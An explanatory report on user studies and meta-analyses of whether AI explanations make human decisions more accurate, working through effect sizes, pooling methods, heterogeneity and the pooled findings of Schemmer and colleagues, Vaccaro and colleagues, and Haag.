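# Do AI explanations make human decisions more accurate? The pooled evidence from user studies

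## How experiments measure what an explanation adds to AI advice

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. One of its main uses is decision support. A loan officer, doctor or judge sees the system's prediction about a case, sometimes with an explanation, and then makes the final decision. Designers include explanations partly for transparency and accountability. They also hope that people who see the reasons for a prediction will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

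Experiments disagree on whether explanations help people make more accurate decisions. Some found better decisions with explanations, while others found no difference or even worse decisions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) both start from this disagreement. Both are meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many separate studies. The meta-analyses on this question leave room for three readings: explanations may add nothing measurable to accuracy, add a small gain, or help only under certain conditions. Each reading is a claim about how much explanations change accuracy, which a single experiment can measure only roughly.

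### The experimental conditions

In a typical experiment, participants judge a series of cases for which the researchers already know the answer, such as whether a defendant will reoffend within two years or whether a hotel review is genuine. The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of three conditions. *Unaided* participants see only the description of the case. Participants in the *advice only* condition also see the AI's prediction, and those in the *advice with explanation* condition see both the prediction and an explanation of it. Participants always make the final choice, and their score is the share of cases they get right. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average, so a difference in scores that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to what the participants saw.

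Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) ran this design in full in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each combination of three conditions and two tasks. One task was to judge from census records whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. The other was to judge whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, using records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system for defendants. Each participant did 10 practice trials and 50 scored ones. Both possible answers were right equally often, so guessing would score 50%. After every choice, participants learned whether it was correct, which is called outcome feedback.

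The table gives average accuracy in percent. The participants' figures come from the charts in Schemmer and colleagues, and the AI's come from the original paper.

| Task | Unaided | Advice only | Advice with explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | 64.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 63.7 | 63.9 | 60.0 | 69.2 |

On the income task, people with advice and an explanation were 9 points more accurate than unaided people, and people with advice only were 6 points more accurate. The gain from advice alone is consistent with Cau (2025), which notes that showing people the AI's predicted label raises their accuracy over no assistance. The *added effect of explanations* is accuracy under advice with explanation minus accuracy under advice only, here 3 points. The original authors found no statistically significant difference between those two groups (p =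 0.28, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero). Without the advice-only group, all 9 points would have been attributed to the explanation, and the original authors point out that a reader could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions. Haag gives the same warning about the comparison with unaided people.

*AI alone* means the accuracy of the system with no person involved. Papers sometimes use "AI alone" or "AI-only" for the condition in which a person sees a prediction without an explanation, which this report calls advice only. On the income task, the AI alone was about 84% accurate, so participants who copied every prediction would have scored more than ten points above the average of either advised group. Across both tasks, only 14 of the 200 people who received advice were more accurate than the AI that advised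 them.

Some studies depart from this plan by having each participant answer twice. The *User Interaction Dataset for CSCW 2023 paper* (2025), for instance, contains loan decisions that people made before and after seeing the AI's advice. Other studies put each participant through several conditions in turn. Haag excludes these multi-condition studies, as do Schemmer and colleagues, because people carry what they learn in one condition into the next.

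Even a well-run experiment randomly assigns only who is shown an explanation, not who reads it. In the online study reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often spent little time on the explanation and did not always consider it in detail. Consistent with this, Alufaisan and colleagues found that an explanation did not meaningfully lengthen the time people took over a decision. The comparison therefore measures how displaying explanations affects accuracy, whether or not people read them. For a designer deciding whether to add explanations, this is probably more useful to know than the effect on people who study them, but a null result cannot show that explanations would fail to help those people.

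### What counts as an explanation

The explanations participants see may differ greatly from one experiment to another. Suppose a loan applicant earns $40,000 a year and has missed two payments in the past year, and the AI predicts that she will not repay.

A *feature attribution* shows how much each piece of information moved the prediction. For example, the missed payments count heavily towards default, and the steady income counts a little against it. An *example-based* explanation shows comparable past applicants, such as three people with similar incomes and missed payments who did not repay. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the prediction, such as "with no missed payments, the prediction would have been repayment". A *rule-based* explanation gives an if-then rule that covers the case, such as "if an applicant has missed two or more payments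 and earns under $50,000, predict default". Alufaisan and colleagues used a kind of rule called an *anchor*, for which the prediction stays the same whatever the applicant's other details are. A *confidence score* is the AI's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right, such as 80%.

Researchers call these explanations local because each concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. Cau and Spano compared local, feature-based explanations with global ones in two user studies, one on loan approval and one on screening job candidates.

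Researchers disagree about whether a confidence score counts as an explanation. A score such as "80%" gives no reasons for a prediction, but it helps a person judge when to doubt it. Schemmer and colleagues count it as an explanation, so "advice only" in their analysis always means the prediction alone. Haag allows confidence scores in the advice-only condition. In an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, some participants saw predictions with confidence scores, and others saw highlighted words as well. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, both groups received explanations, so the experiment has no advice-only group and is left out of their main comparison. Haag includes it, using the group that saw only confidence scores with the predictions as the advice-only group. Haag also groups anchors, which are rules about what leaves a prediction unchanged, with counterfactuals,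 which are changes that reverse it, because the two are logical opposites. Results for a rule-based format can therefore appear under a counterfactual label.

### Hedges' g, worked on the reoffending task

To combine studies, meta-analysts first put each result on a common scale. The usual choice here is Hedges' g, which some papers call the standardized mean difference or SMD. It expresses the gap between two group averages in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

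g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ is the average accuracy with explanations and M₂ the average with advice only. S is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups,

S = √[ ((n₁ − 1)S₁² + (n₂ − 1)S₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ],

and J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) is a correction that shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to overstate it. A positive g means that people did better with explanations.

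In the chart of results by Schemmer and colleagues, the figures for the reoffending task are 60.0% correct with explanations and 63.9% with advice only, with a standard deviation of 7.04 points and 50 people in each group. The gap is −3.9 points, and −3.9 / 7.04 = −0.554. With 100 people in total, J = 1 − 3/391 = 0.992, so g = −0.55. The standard error, which measures how far g would wander by chance if someone repeated the experiment, is approximately

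SE = √[ (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g² / (2(n₁ + n₂)) ] = √(0.040 + 0.0015) = 0.204.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.95 to −0.15, and excludes zero. On these numbers, explanations made people clearly worse at the task, and an ordinary t-test would give a p-value of about 0.007.

Alufaisan and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between any two of the three conditions in their own tests on this task, and every p-value was above 0.75. Only part of the discrepancy between the two accounts has a known explanation.

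The standard deviation is the most likely source of the problem. For the reoffending task, the original paper gives an average and a standard deviation only for the unaided group (63.7% and 9.24 points). It shows the other two groups only as points with error bars in a figure. Schemmer and colleagues recovered missing standard deviations from standard errors and confidence intervals. This is a routine step, and the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, gives a formula that divides the width of a 95% interval by about 4 and multiplies the result by the square root of the group size. For a group of 50, an interval of exactly 2 points either side of the average gives a standard deviation of 7.04. The standard deviations for the income task, 10.56 in both advised groups, match an interval of exactly 3 points either side. These round numbers suggest that Schemmer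 and colleagues read the intervals off a figure by eye, although they also wrote to authors for missing data and may have got the values that way.

A standard deviation of 7.04 is implausibly small. If everyone had a 60% chance of being right on each of 50 trials, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 points. A figure of 7.04 would therefore mean that people differed almost not at all in how good they were at the task. The test statistics in the original paper, together with the overall spread of scores, imply a typical standard deviation within groups of about 9.8. With that figure, the same gap of 3.9 points gives g = −0.39, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.00.

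The tests differ as well. Alufaisan and colleagues used Tukey's procedure, which requires stronger evidence for each pair of groups because comparing many pairs makes a chance difference more likely. With a standard deviation of 9.8, a gap of 3.9 points would give a p of about 0.35 if the procedure covered all six groups, and about 0.11 if it covered only three. Neither is above 0.75, which would require a gap of under 3 points in the data, so one or both of the averages in the chart are probably off too. The original paper does not print these averages, so we can't check them. It is safest to treat −0.55 as an overstatement of any harm the explanations did in this experiment. It is also the most negative result that Schemmer and colleagues pool for the added effect.

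### Pooling many studies

Even with perfect figures, one experiment of this size provides little evidence about small effects. Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, and they argue that low statistical power does not explain their null result. That is fair for medium effects, but with 50 people per group, the confidence interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A study would need roughly 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true g of 0.1. None of the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pool for this comparison is close to that size, which is the main reason for pooling them.

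A pooled effect is a weighted average of the studies' g values. It equals the sum of each g times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. In the simplest version, described in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), the weight is 1/SE², the inverse of the estimate's variance, so precise studies, which are mostly large ones, count for more. This is a fixed-effect analysis, and its usual interpretation assumes that every study estimates the same true effect.

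That assumption is hard to believe when one study covers dog breeds and another covers insulin doses. A random-effects analysis instead assumes that each study has its own true effect and that these effects vary around an average, with variance τ² (tau squared). The formula in Cochrane's teaching material adds this variance to the denominator of each study's weight, giving 1/(SE² + τ²).

Adding the between-study variance, τ², to each study's own variance makes the weights much more equal. In Schemmer and colleagues' comparison of advice with and without explanations, the largest experiment has groups of 152 and 160 people and a variance of about 0.013. One of the smallest has nine people per group and a variance of about 0.23. Under fixed-effect weights, the large experiment would count about eighteen times as much as the small one. With the estimated τ² of 0.074 added to both variances,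 it counts three and a half times as much, and the weights are 15.7% and 4.5%. The reoffending task gets 11.8%. Small studies can therefore affect a random-effects average substantially, and if they tend to be flawed, or to be published only when their results are striking, those problems affect the average too.

Meta-analysts also have to account for shared comparison groups. An experiment on online toxicity compared three kinds of explanation with a single advice-only group. For their analysis, Schemmer and colleagues split that group into three groups of 27 to avoid counting the same participants three times. Haag makes the same adjustment. The adjustment corrects the weights, but if the advice-only group did unusually well by chance, all three estimates would still be too low.

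Two intervals can accompany the pooled effect, and they answer different questions. The *confidence interval* is the range of values for the average effect that the data are compatible with. The *prediction interval* is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall. Deeks and colleagues give a simple formula for it,

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where M is the pooled effect, SE is now the standard error of M, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. As studies accumulate, SE shrinks and the confidence interval closes in on the average. The prediction interval does not close in the same way, because τ² stays where it is.

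Suppose that 30 studies gave a pooled g of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.04 and a τ of 0.25 (the numbers are invented). The confidence interval would run from 0.02 to 0.18, which suggests that explanations help a little on average. The prediction interval would run from −0.42 to 0.62, so explanations would still lower accuracy in many settings. The confidence interval is enough for someone who wants to know whether explanations help in general, but a hospital or bank considering them for one task needs the prediction interval.

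Prediction intervals rely on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve, and they can be much too wide or too narrow when there are few studies. Deeks and colleagues encourage using them when there are about five or more. The width of the confidence interval also depends on the method used to calculate it. Schemmer and colleagues tested their pooled effect with a standard normal distribution, which can produce intervals that are too narrow when studies are few. Haag used the Knapp-Hartung adjustment, which generally widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about τ². Ignoring the scatter altogether is worse. According to *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, doing so makes the confidence interval too narrow and may wrongly imply that the studies share a common effect. It also reports potentially moderate or large scatter in 26 of 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used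 a random-effects model.

The usual summary of that scatter is *I²*, the share of the variation between study results that sampling error does not explain. Its starting point is Q, a total of the squared distances between each study's g and the fixed-effect average, with each distance weighted by the study's precision. If sampling error were the only source of variation, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one. I² is the excess as a share of the whole:

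I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q,

with k for the number of studies, and a floor at zero. The two tasks of Alufaisan and colleagues make a compact example. In the chart their effects are −0.55 for reoffending and 0.28 for income, Q is about 8.4, and I² is (8.4 − 1)/8.4, or 88%. Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide in which values up to 40% might not matter and values from 75% upwards are considerable, though they warn against leaning on thresholds, especially with few studies.

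They also advise anyone who finds high heterogeneity to check first that the data are correct. In this example, some of the apparent conflict came from how the numbers were extracted. With a standard deviation of 9.8 for both tasks, the effects become −0.39 and 0.30, and I² drops to about 83%, which is still high. I² can also mislead because it is a proportion. If all the studies are very large, sampling error almost vanishes and I² can approach 100% even when true effects differ by trivial amounts. The width of the prediction interval is a better guide to how much explanations help in some settings and hurt in others.

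### From g back to percentage points

Multiplying g by the standard deviation of accuracy converts it to percentage points, which are easier to interpret. If the standard deviation is near 10 points, g = 0.1 is about one percentage point, or one more correct decision in every hundred. The hypothetical prediction interval above would then range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 6.

Ten points is a reasonable but rough figure for the standard deviation. In the experiments that Schemmer and colleagues pool to estimate the added effect of explanations, standard deviations run from about 5 to 12 points, so g = 0.1 corresponds to a gain of between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Some of that range reflects the design of the experiments more than differences between participants. A participant's score is steadier over 50 questions than over 10, so a longer test usually has a smaller standard deviation, and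 the same gain in accuracy then produces a larger g. A gain of 3 points, for example, is g = 0.6 where the standard deviation is 5, and 0.25 where it is 12.

According to Cochrane's handbook, standardizing assumes that standard deviations differ between studies because the measuring scales differ, and it misleads when the participants or the tests themselves vary. The method is meant for outcomes measured on different scales, such as several depression questionnaires. Accuracy is measured from 0 to 100% in every study, and for such cases the handbook allows a plain average of the differences in percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag both used g instead. Their results convert to percentage points only approximately, so no argument about whether explanations work should depend on a few tenths of a point.

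## The view that explanations add no measurable accuracy

On this view, an AI's prediction makes people more accurate, but showing an explanation beside it adds no accuracy that experiments can detect. Most of the support comes from two meta-analyses. Schemmer and colleagues pooled a small number of randomized comparisons between AI advice with and without explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled far more experiments but tested the effect of explanations only as a secondary question.

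### The first pooled estimate

Schemmer and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and had found 393 articles by February 2022. They kept those with a user study that measured how well people did a task both unaided and with an AI's help, then looked for others among the articles these cited and the articles that cited them. This gave them 33 articles.

The cut from 33 to nine was mostly for comparability. The analysis covered only classification tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, because these made up the largest group. It used only experiments that measured average accuracy, and it excluded those that put the same people through several conditions. It also excluded articles that lacked the group sizes or the spread of scores needed to calculate g.

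Only six of the nine articles have an advice-only group. These six provide 11 comparisons with 999 observations in total. The table lists the comparisons from the most negative effect to the most positive, using the figures in Schemmer and colleagues' chart.

| Task and explanation | Advice only (%) | Advice with explanation (%) | Difference (points) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, anchor rule | 63.9 | 60.0 | −3.9 | −0.55 |
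| Income, feature attribution | 70.0 | 65.5 | −4.5 | −0.49 |
| Online toxicity, highlighted keywords | 52.5 | 51.8 | −0.7 | −0.09 |
| Income, confidence score | 70.0 | 69.8 | −0.2 | −0.03 |
| Online toxicity, full highlighting | 52.5 | 52.4 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Online toxicity, partial highlighting | 52.5 | 52.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| Dog breeds, confidence score | 79.9 | 80.1 | +0.2 | 0.02 |
| Income, anchor rule | 70.0 | 73.0 | +3.0 | 0.28 |
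| Fat content of meals, examples and rules | 68.0 | 74.0 | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| Insulin dose, rules | 65.0 | 70.0 | +5.0 | 0.59 |
| Insulin dose, examples | 65.0 | 73.0 | +8.0 | 1.36 |

The pooled effect is g = 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30, p = 0.53). I² is 57%, and the prediction interval runs from −0.59 to 0.74, so Schemmer and colleagues expect explanations to help in some new settings and hurt in others.

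The individual results also support this view. Five of the 11 differences are smaller than one percentage point, and they account for just over half of the weight. The largest experiment, on dog breeds, found a difference of 0.2 points. Only one of the six articles, on the fat content of meals, reported a significant benefit over advice alone. The biggest effect in the table, for insulin doses explained with examples, comes from 15 people who saw explanations and eight who did not. Without that result, the same method gives a pooled effect of 0.01.

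### How explanations can change decisions without improving them

Explanations could also plausibly change people's decisions without making them more accurate. To raise accuracy, explanations have to correct more decisions than they make wrong. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and each of them is right on 15 of those. After seeing the AI's explanations, the person switches to its answer in ten of the 30. If the explanations are equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong, the person gains five correct answers and loses five, so accuracy stays the same.

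Several experiments fit this pattern. In the insulin study, people followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. Bansal and colleagues found the same in their experiment with highlighted words. Alufaisan and colleagues found that participants could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but that explanations did not significantly improve this ability. In the toxicity experiment, highlighting led people to miss more toxic comments but flag fewer harmless ones. Of the articles Schemmer and colleagues reviewed, only the one on meals reported that explanations helped people separate good advice from bad.

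Confidence scores did not raise accuracy on the income task, though they should have helped. The experimenters attributed this to people and the AI tending to be unsure about the same cases. A low score would then mostly have warned people about cases they already found hard.

The gains and losses cancel only if the person and the AI are right about equally often when they disagree. If the AI is usually right in those cases, explanations raise accuracy even if they persuade people to follow its wrong advice as often as its right advice.

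### The larger gain over unaided people

Schemmer and colleagues also compared unaided people with people who received both advice and an explanation. Across 33 comparisons and 5,083 participants, the pooled effect was 0.59 (interval 0.39 to 0.79). This figure includes the effect of the prediction as well as any effect of the explanation, and 26 of the 33 comparisons come from experiments with no advice-only group to separate the two.

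Where such a group exists, most of the gain usually comes from the prediction. In the dog-breed experiment, unaided people were 68.1% accurate. The prediction raised that to 79.9%, and the confidence score raised it to 80.1%. Even in the experiment on meals, the most favourable of those with all three conditions, the prediction accounted for 21.5 points of the improvement and the explanation for 6. (Subtracting 0.07 from 0.59 would not give the average effect of advice alone, because the two averages come from largely different experiments.)

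The same problem affects a result that readers could mistake for a finding about explanations. Schemmer and colleagues split the comparisons with unaided people by type of data. The effect was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.93, on text such as product reviews and law school admission questions. It was 0.01, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.26, on tabular data such as criminal records. The difference is highly significant, and Schemmer and colleagues conclude that AI assistance with explanations works better on text.

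AI predictions and explanations together may help people more with text than with tabular data, but the baseline is people with no AI at all. If predictions alone were more useful for reviews than for reoffending, the same gap would appear without explanations. Only three of the 23 text comparisons come from an experiment that also had a group that saw only the AI's advice. In that experiment, on toxicity, explanations changed accuracy by less than a point. The tabular evidence is also limited, with eight comparisons from only two articles. The gap is therefore no evidence that explanations help more with one kind of data than with the other.

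### A larger meta-analysis of people working with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues studied when people and AI do better together than either does alone. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 74 of the 5,126 papers they found met their criteria. Each paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The 74 papers contain 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several conditions or measures.

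Results from the same experiment tend to resemble one another because they share a task, an AI and often a comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which separates sampling error, variation between results within an experiment, and variation between experiments. This prevents an experiment with a dozen results from counting as a dozen independent experiments.

They calculated two main outcomes. *Synergy* is how far the person and the AI together beat the better of the two working alone, and it is negative when they fall short. *Augmentation* is how far they beat the unaided person. Average synergy was −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone. Average augmentation was 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74), close to Schemmer and colleagues' 0.59. The augmentation figure may be somewhat inflated, because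 tests for publication bias suggested that studies showing a gain over unaided people were more likely to be published.

Vaccaro and colleagues then tested moderators, which are study features that might go with larger or smaller effects. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to synergy or augmentation. The table gives the estimates and their 95% confidence intervals, from the supplement to the preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024).

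| Condition | Effect sizes | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| With confidence scores | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| Without confidence scores | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

Results with explanations were slightly worse than those without on both outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues called the lack of an effect surprising, given how much attention explanations have received. They suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and more on the type of task, how accurate the person and the AI each are alone, and how the two divide the work.

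The intervals are a safer guide than the p-values printed beside these estimates in the supplement, which are easy to misread. As one reviewer noted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the article, each p-value tests whether an estimate differs from its baseline, not whether results with explanations differ from results without them. The p-value for synergy with explanations is also inconsistent with its interval, because it is 0.21 even though the interval excludes zero.

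This strongly supports the view in one respect. The data set is much larger than Schemmer and colleagues' and includes doctors and students as well as online workers. Two teams using different methods failed to find a benefit.

### A non-significant effect is not a zero effect

Schemmer and colleagues write in their abstract that they find "no effect of explanations" compared with predictions alone. The data support only the more careful statement in their results, that they find no significant difference.

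The experiments are as consistent with a true average effect of 0.14 as with zero, because the estimate of 0.07 lies halfway between the two. The p-value of 0.53 is not the probability that explanations have no effect.

The confidence interval is wide enough to include both a gain and a loss in accuracy. If the standard deviation is 9 or 10 percentage points, the interval's upper end of 0.30 is a gain of about three points, and its lower end is a loss of about one and a half. Pooling the differences in the table directly in percentage points, without converting them to g, gives a similar result. The average gain is 0.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 2.6. A bank that makes 10,000 loan decisions a year would get 260 more right at the top of that range and 100 fewer at the bottom.

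The analysis had so few data that it was unlikely to detect a small benefit. The standard error of the pooled effect is about 0.12, so the chance of a significant result reaches 80% only if the true average effect is about 0.33 or more. If the true average were 0.1, the chance would be about 14%.

To show that explanations add nothing worth having, researchers would need an equivalence test, which means choosing the smallest gain that matters and showing that the true average is very probably below it. If that threshold is g = 0.1, or about one percentage point, these 11 comparisons fail the test, because the 90% interval it usually relies on runs from −0.12 to 0.26, well above the threshold. Even if the true average were exactly zero, researchers would need about 130 such comparisons for an 80% chance of passing.

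The estimate also depends heavily on single results. Dropping the insulin result with examples lowers it to 0.01, while dropping the reoffending result raises it to 0.14. Using the more realistic standard deviation of 9.8 for both of Alufaisan and colleagues' tasks gives a pooled effect of 0.09. Two of the 11 comparisons, with a fifth of the total weight, test confidence scores, which Haag does not treat as explanations. Without them, the pooled effect is 0.11, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. Most of these changes raise the estimate, but none makes it significant.

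Explanations could matter in individual experiments even if their average effect were exactly zero. If they had no effect in any experiment, the true effects would all be zero, and the results would differ only by chance. Schemmer and colleagues rejected the idea that the true effects are all the same, with a p-value just under 0.01. The more realistic standard deviations raise that to about 0.03, and some of the groups are tiny, so this evidence is not overwhelming. Still, it counts against the strictest version of the view, that explanations never affect accuracy. The same 11 comparisons that show no clear average gain suggest that explanations help in some experiments and do harm in others.

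The data support only the weaker claim that, by early 2022, nobody had shown that explanations raise accuracy on average. Haag's later meta-analysis, which also compares randomized groups with and without explanations, points to a small gain.

### The limits of comparing different experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' result has a different weakness because nobody randomly assigned the 106 experiments to include or omit explanations. Researchers who chose to test explanations may also have chosen harder tasks, more accurate AIs or different participants, and any of these differences could hide a benefit of explanations or make one appear where none exists.

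The two tasks in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment show how this can happen. On the income task, people with explanations scored 73.0%, 10.9 points below the AI alone (83.9%). On the reoffending task, people with advice only scored 63.9%, 5.3 points below the AI alone (69.2%). If two teams had each published one of these results, comparing them would make explanations appear to reduce synergy by 5.6 points, even though on the income task people with explanations scored 3 points higher than people with advice only.

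Some experiments in the data set, including this one, tested people both with and without explanations. In those experiments the baseline cancels out, so the difference in synergy, measured in percentage points, is the added effect of explanations. But the moderator analysis combines these comparisons with comparisons between unrelated experiments, which differ a great deal. I² for synergy is 97.7%, and according to the preprint's supplement, variation between experiments accounts for 73.8 of those percentage points. This variation makes a difference of a few hundredths between results with and without explanations hard to interpret.

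The comparison is also not very precise. Augmentation is 0.03 lower with explanations than without. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about −0.20 to 0.14. This is only a rough guide, because some experiments contribute to both estimates, but it suggests that the analysis, even taken at face value, is compatible with an added effect of 0.1.

The choice of outcome also matters, because synergy is a much higher bar than the added effect of explanations. On the income task, an explanation would have had to add almost 14 points to the advice-only score just to match the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) states in its subtitle that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", another name for synergy. That could be true even if explanations raised accuracy by a point or two in every experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues' advice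 to look beyond explanations is reasonable for someone who wants a combination that beats both the person and the AI. It is less helpful to a hospital or court where a person must make the final decision and the choice is whether to show an explanation with the prediction.

Finally, explanations can have no effect on average and still matter in combination with something else. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations might interact with other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) has since reanalysed the same 370 effect sizes and reports that the results with explanations depend on whether participants received outcome feedback.

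## The view that explanations add a small gain, and how well it holds up

On this view, explanations raise accuracy on average, but by too little for the first meta-analysis to detect with the number of studies it had. The main evidence comes from Haag, who pooled about six times as many comparisons of advice with and without explanations as Schemmer and colleagues did. Haag found an average gain of g = 0.09, or a little under one percentage point. The confidence interval barely excludes zero, so the finding could change depending on which studies are trusted, what counts as advice without an explanation, and how multiple results from the same study are handled.

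### How Haag chose the experiments

Haag searched three databases (Scopus, Web of Science and EBSCOhost) and found 786 records after removing duplicates. Following citations to and from the relevant articles added another 223. Haag and a research assistant screened everything independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 235 reports of behavioural experiments that tested feature attributions, counterfactuals or examples and measured how well people did a task.

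Only 27 of the 235 reports met the remaining criteria. Of the rest, 82 lacked a suitable comparison group, either unaided or with advice only. Another 47 had an unsuitable design, such as putting the same people through several conditions, and 37 did not measure accuracy on two-way decisions. In 19, participants did not see the explanation during the task. Haag dropped 15 more because participants had to guess what the AI would predict, which is a different skill from getting the answer right. The last eight gave no usable standard deviation, and requests for one went unanswered.

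These rules make the experiments easier to compare, but they limit the results to classification tasks in which people see the explanation on screen while deciding. The results don't cover people who study explanations first and then decide later cases without them. Haag also left out some conditions within the chosen articles, including randomly generated explanations and the least accurate AI in an experiment on offensive tweets. The average therefore describes genuine explanations, mostly from reasonably accurate systems.

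The 27 articles contain 33 studies. Four of the articles compare explanations only with unaided people, so only the other 23, with 29 studies, measure the added effect of explanations. These 29 studies provide 68 comparisons with about 7,706 participants, who did tasks such as picking out poisonous mushrooms, spotting rotten strawberries, diagnosing neurological disorders and predicting whether a borrower would repay.

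### A small but significant average

Across the 68 comparisons, the pooled effect is 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, p = 0.02), with an I² of 50%. Haag also compared AI advice plus an explanation with no advice, and found an effect of 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76) from 38 comparisons and about 4,589 participants. Haag concludes that most of this improvement comes from the AI's advice and little from the explanations.

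The new estimate is consistent with the earlier one. Schemmer and colleagues found a non-significant effect of 0.07, and Haag's whole interval fits inside theirs. Haag's estimate is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.04, a third of theirs. That gave Haag roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1, compared with about one in seven for Schemmer and colleagues.

An earlier workshop paper from the same project, Haag (2024), *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled 16 studies from 14 papers and also got 0.09, but with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18 and a p-value of 0.074. It concluded that explanations had no detectable effect. Two years later the estimate was the same but the interval was narrower, so the conclusion changed to a small but significant improvement. A reader who compared only the two conclusions would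 think that the evidence had changed direction.

However, the three estimates are not independent. Five of the six articles behind Schemmer and colleagues' estimate are also in Haag's 2026 analysis, and Haag used their summary statistics where an article lacked an exact standard deviation. The doubtful figures for Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task may therefore have carried over into Haag's analysis. One bad number has little effect among 68 comparisons, and the pooled effect stays between 0.08 and 0.10 whichever single study is left out.

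Haag also looked for results unusually far from the model's prediction and found five. Without them, the pooled effect is 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.16) and I² falls from 50% to 15%. Haag takes this to mean that a few unusual conditions cause most of the disagreement between studies.

The stability of the average is reassuring, but the fall in I² is less informative than it looks, because removing the most extreme results from any collection makes the rest look more consistent. Chance alone would put about three of the 68 results beyond the cut-off Haag used, even if the model were exactly right. Unless there is a separate reason to think the five removed results are faulty, they may come from settings where explanations helped or hurt a lot.

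Even if the average gain is real, a hospital or bank deciding about a single task can't count on it, because the effect varies between settings. Haag's text gives no prediction interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the reported standard error and I². If all 68 comparisons were equally precise, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.3 and 0.5. Explanations would lower accuracy in about one setting in three. Without the five extreme results, the range shrinks to about −0.1 to 0.3, and explanations would lower accuracy in about one setting in seven.

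### When a gain of one point matters

With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, g = 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.6. For a bank that makes 10,000 loan decisions a year, 0.9 points is 90 more correct decisions. That could easily be worth having, since an explanation costs little to display once the software exists, and Alufaisan and colleagues found that explanations did not meaningfully slow people down. A clinic that sees 300 patients a year would make fewer than three more correct decisions. Neither organisation could easily check whether it was benefiting, because detecting an effect this small takes well over 1,500 people in each group.

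Some researchers would treat a gain of this size as no gain. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which tests a way of combining separate human and AI judgments, uses a 1% region of practical equivalence. This is a band around zero, here one percentage point, chosen in advance, within which a difference is considered too small to matter. Haag's estimate falls just inside such a band, but the upper part of its interval falls outside.

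A fixed band does not account for how serious the mistakes are. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with advice only and 82.7% with explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas correctly identified and the share of harmless lesions correctly identified. The gain of 2.8 points is about three times Haag's average, and few clinics would dismiss it if it also occurred in practice. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The study could not have been included in Haag's pooled estimate, because the same dermatologists worked with and without explanations, and Haag excludes that design.

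Its effect size is not directly comparable with Haag's either. The reported 0.29 matches a calculation that divides the gain by the spread of individual changes. Dividing by the spread of scores, as Hedges' g does, would give about 0.24.

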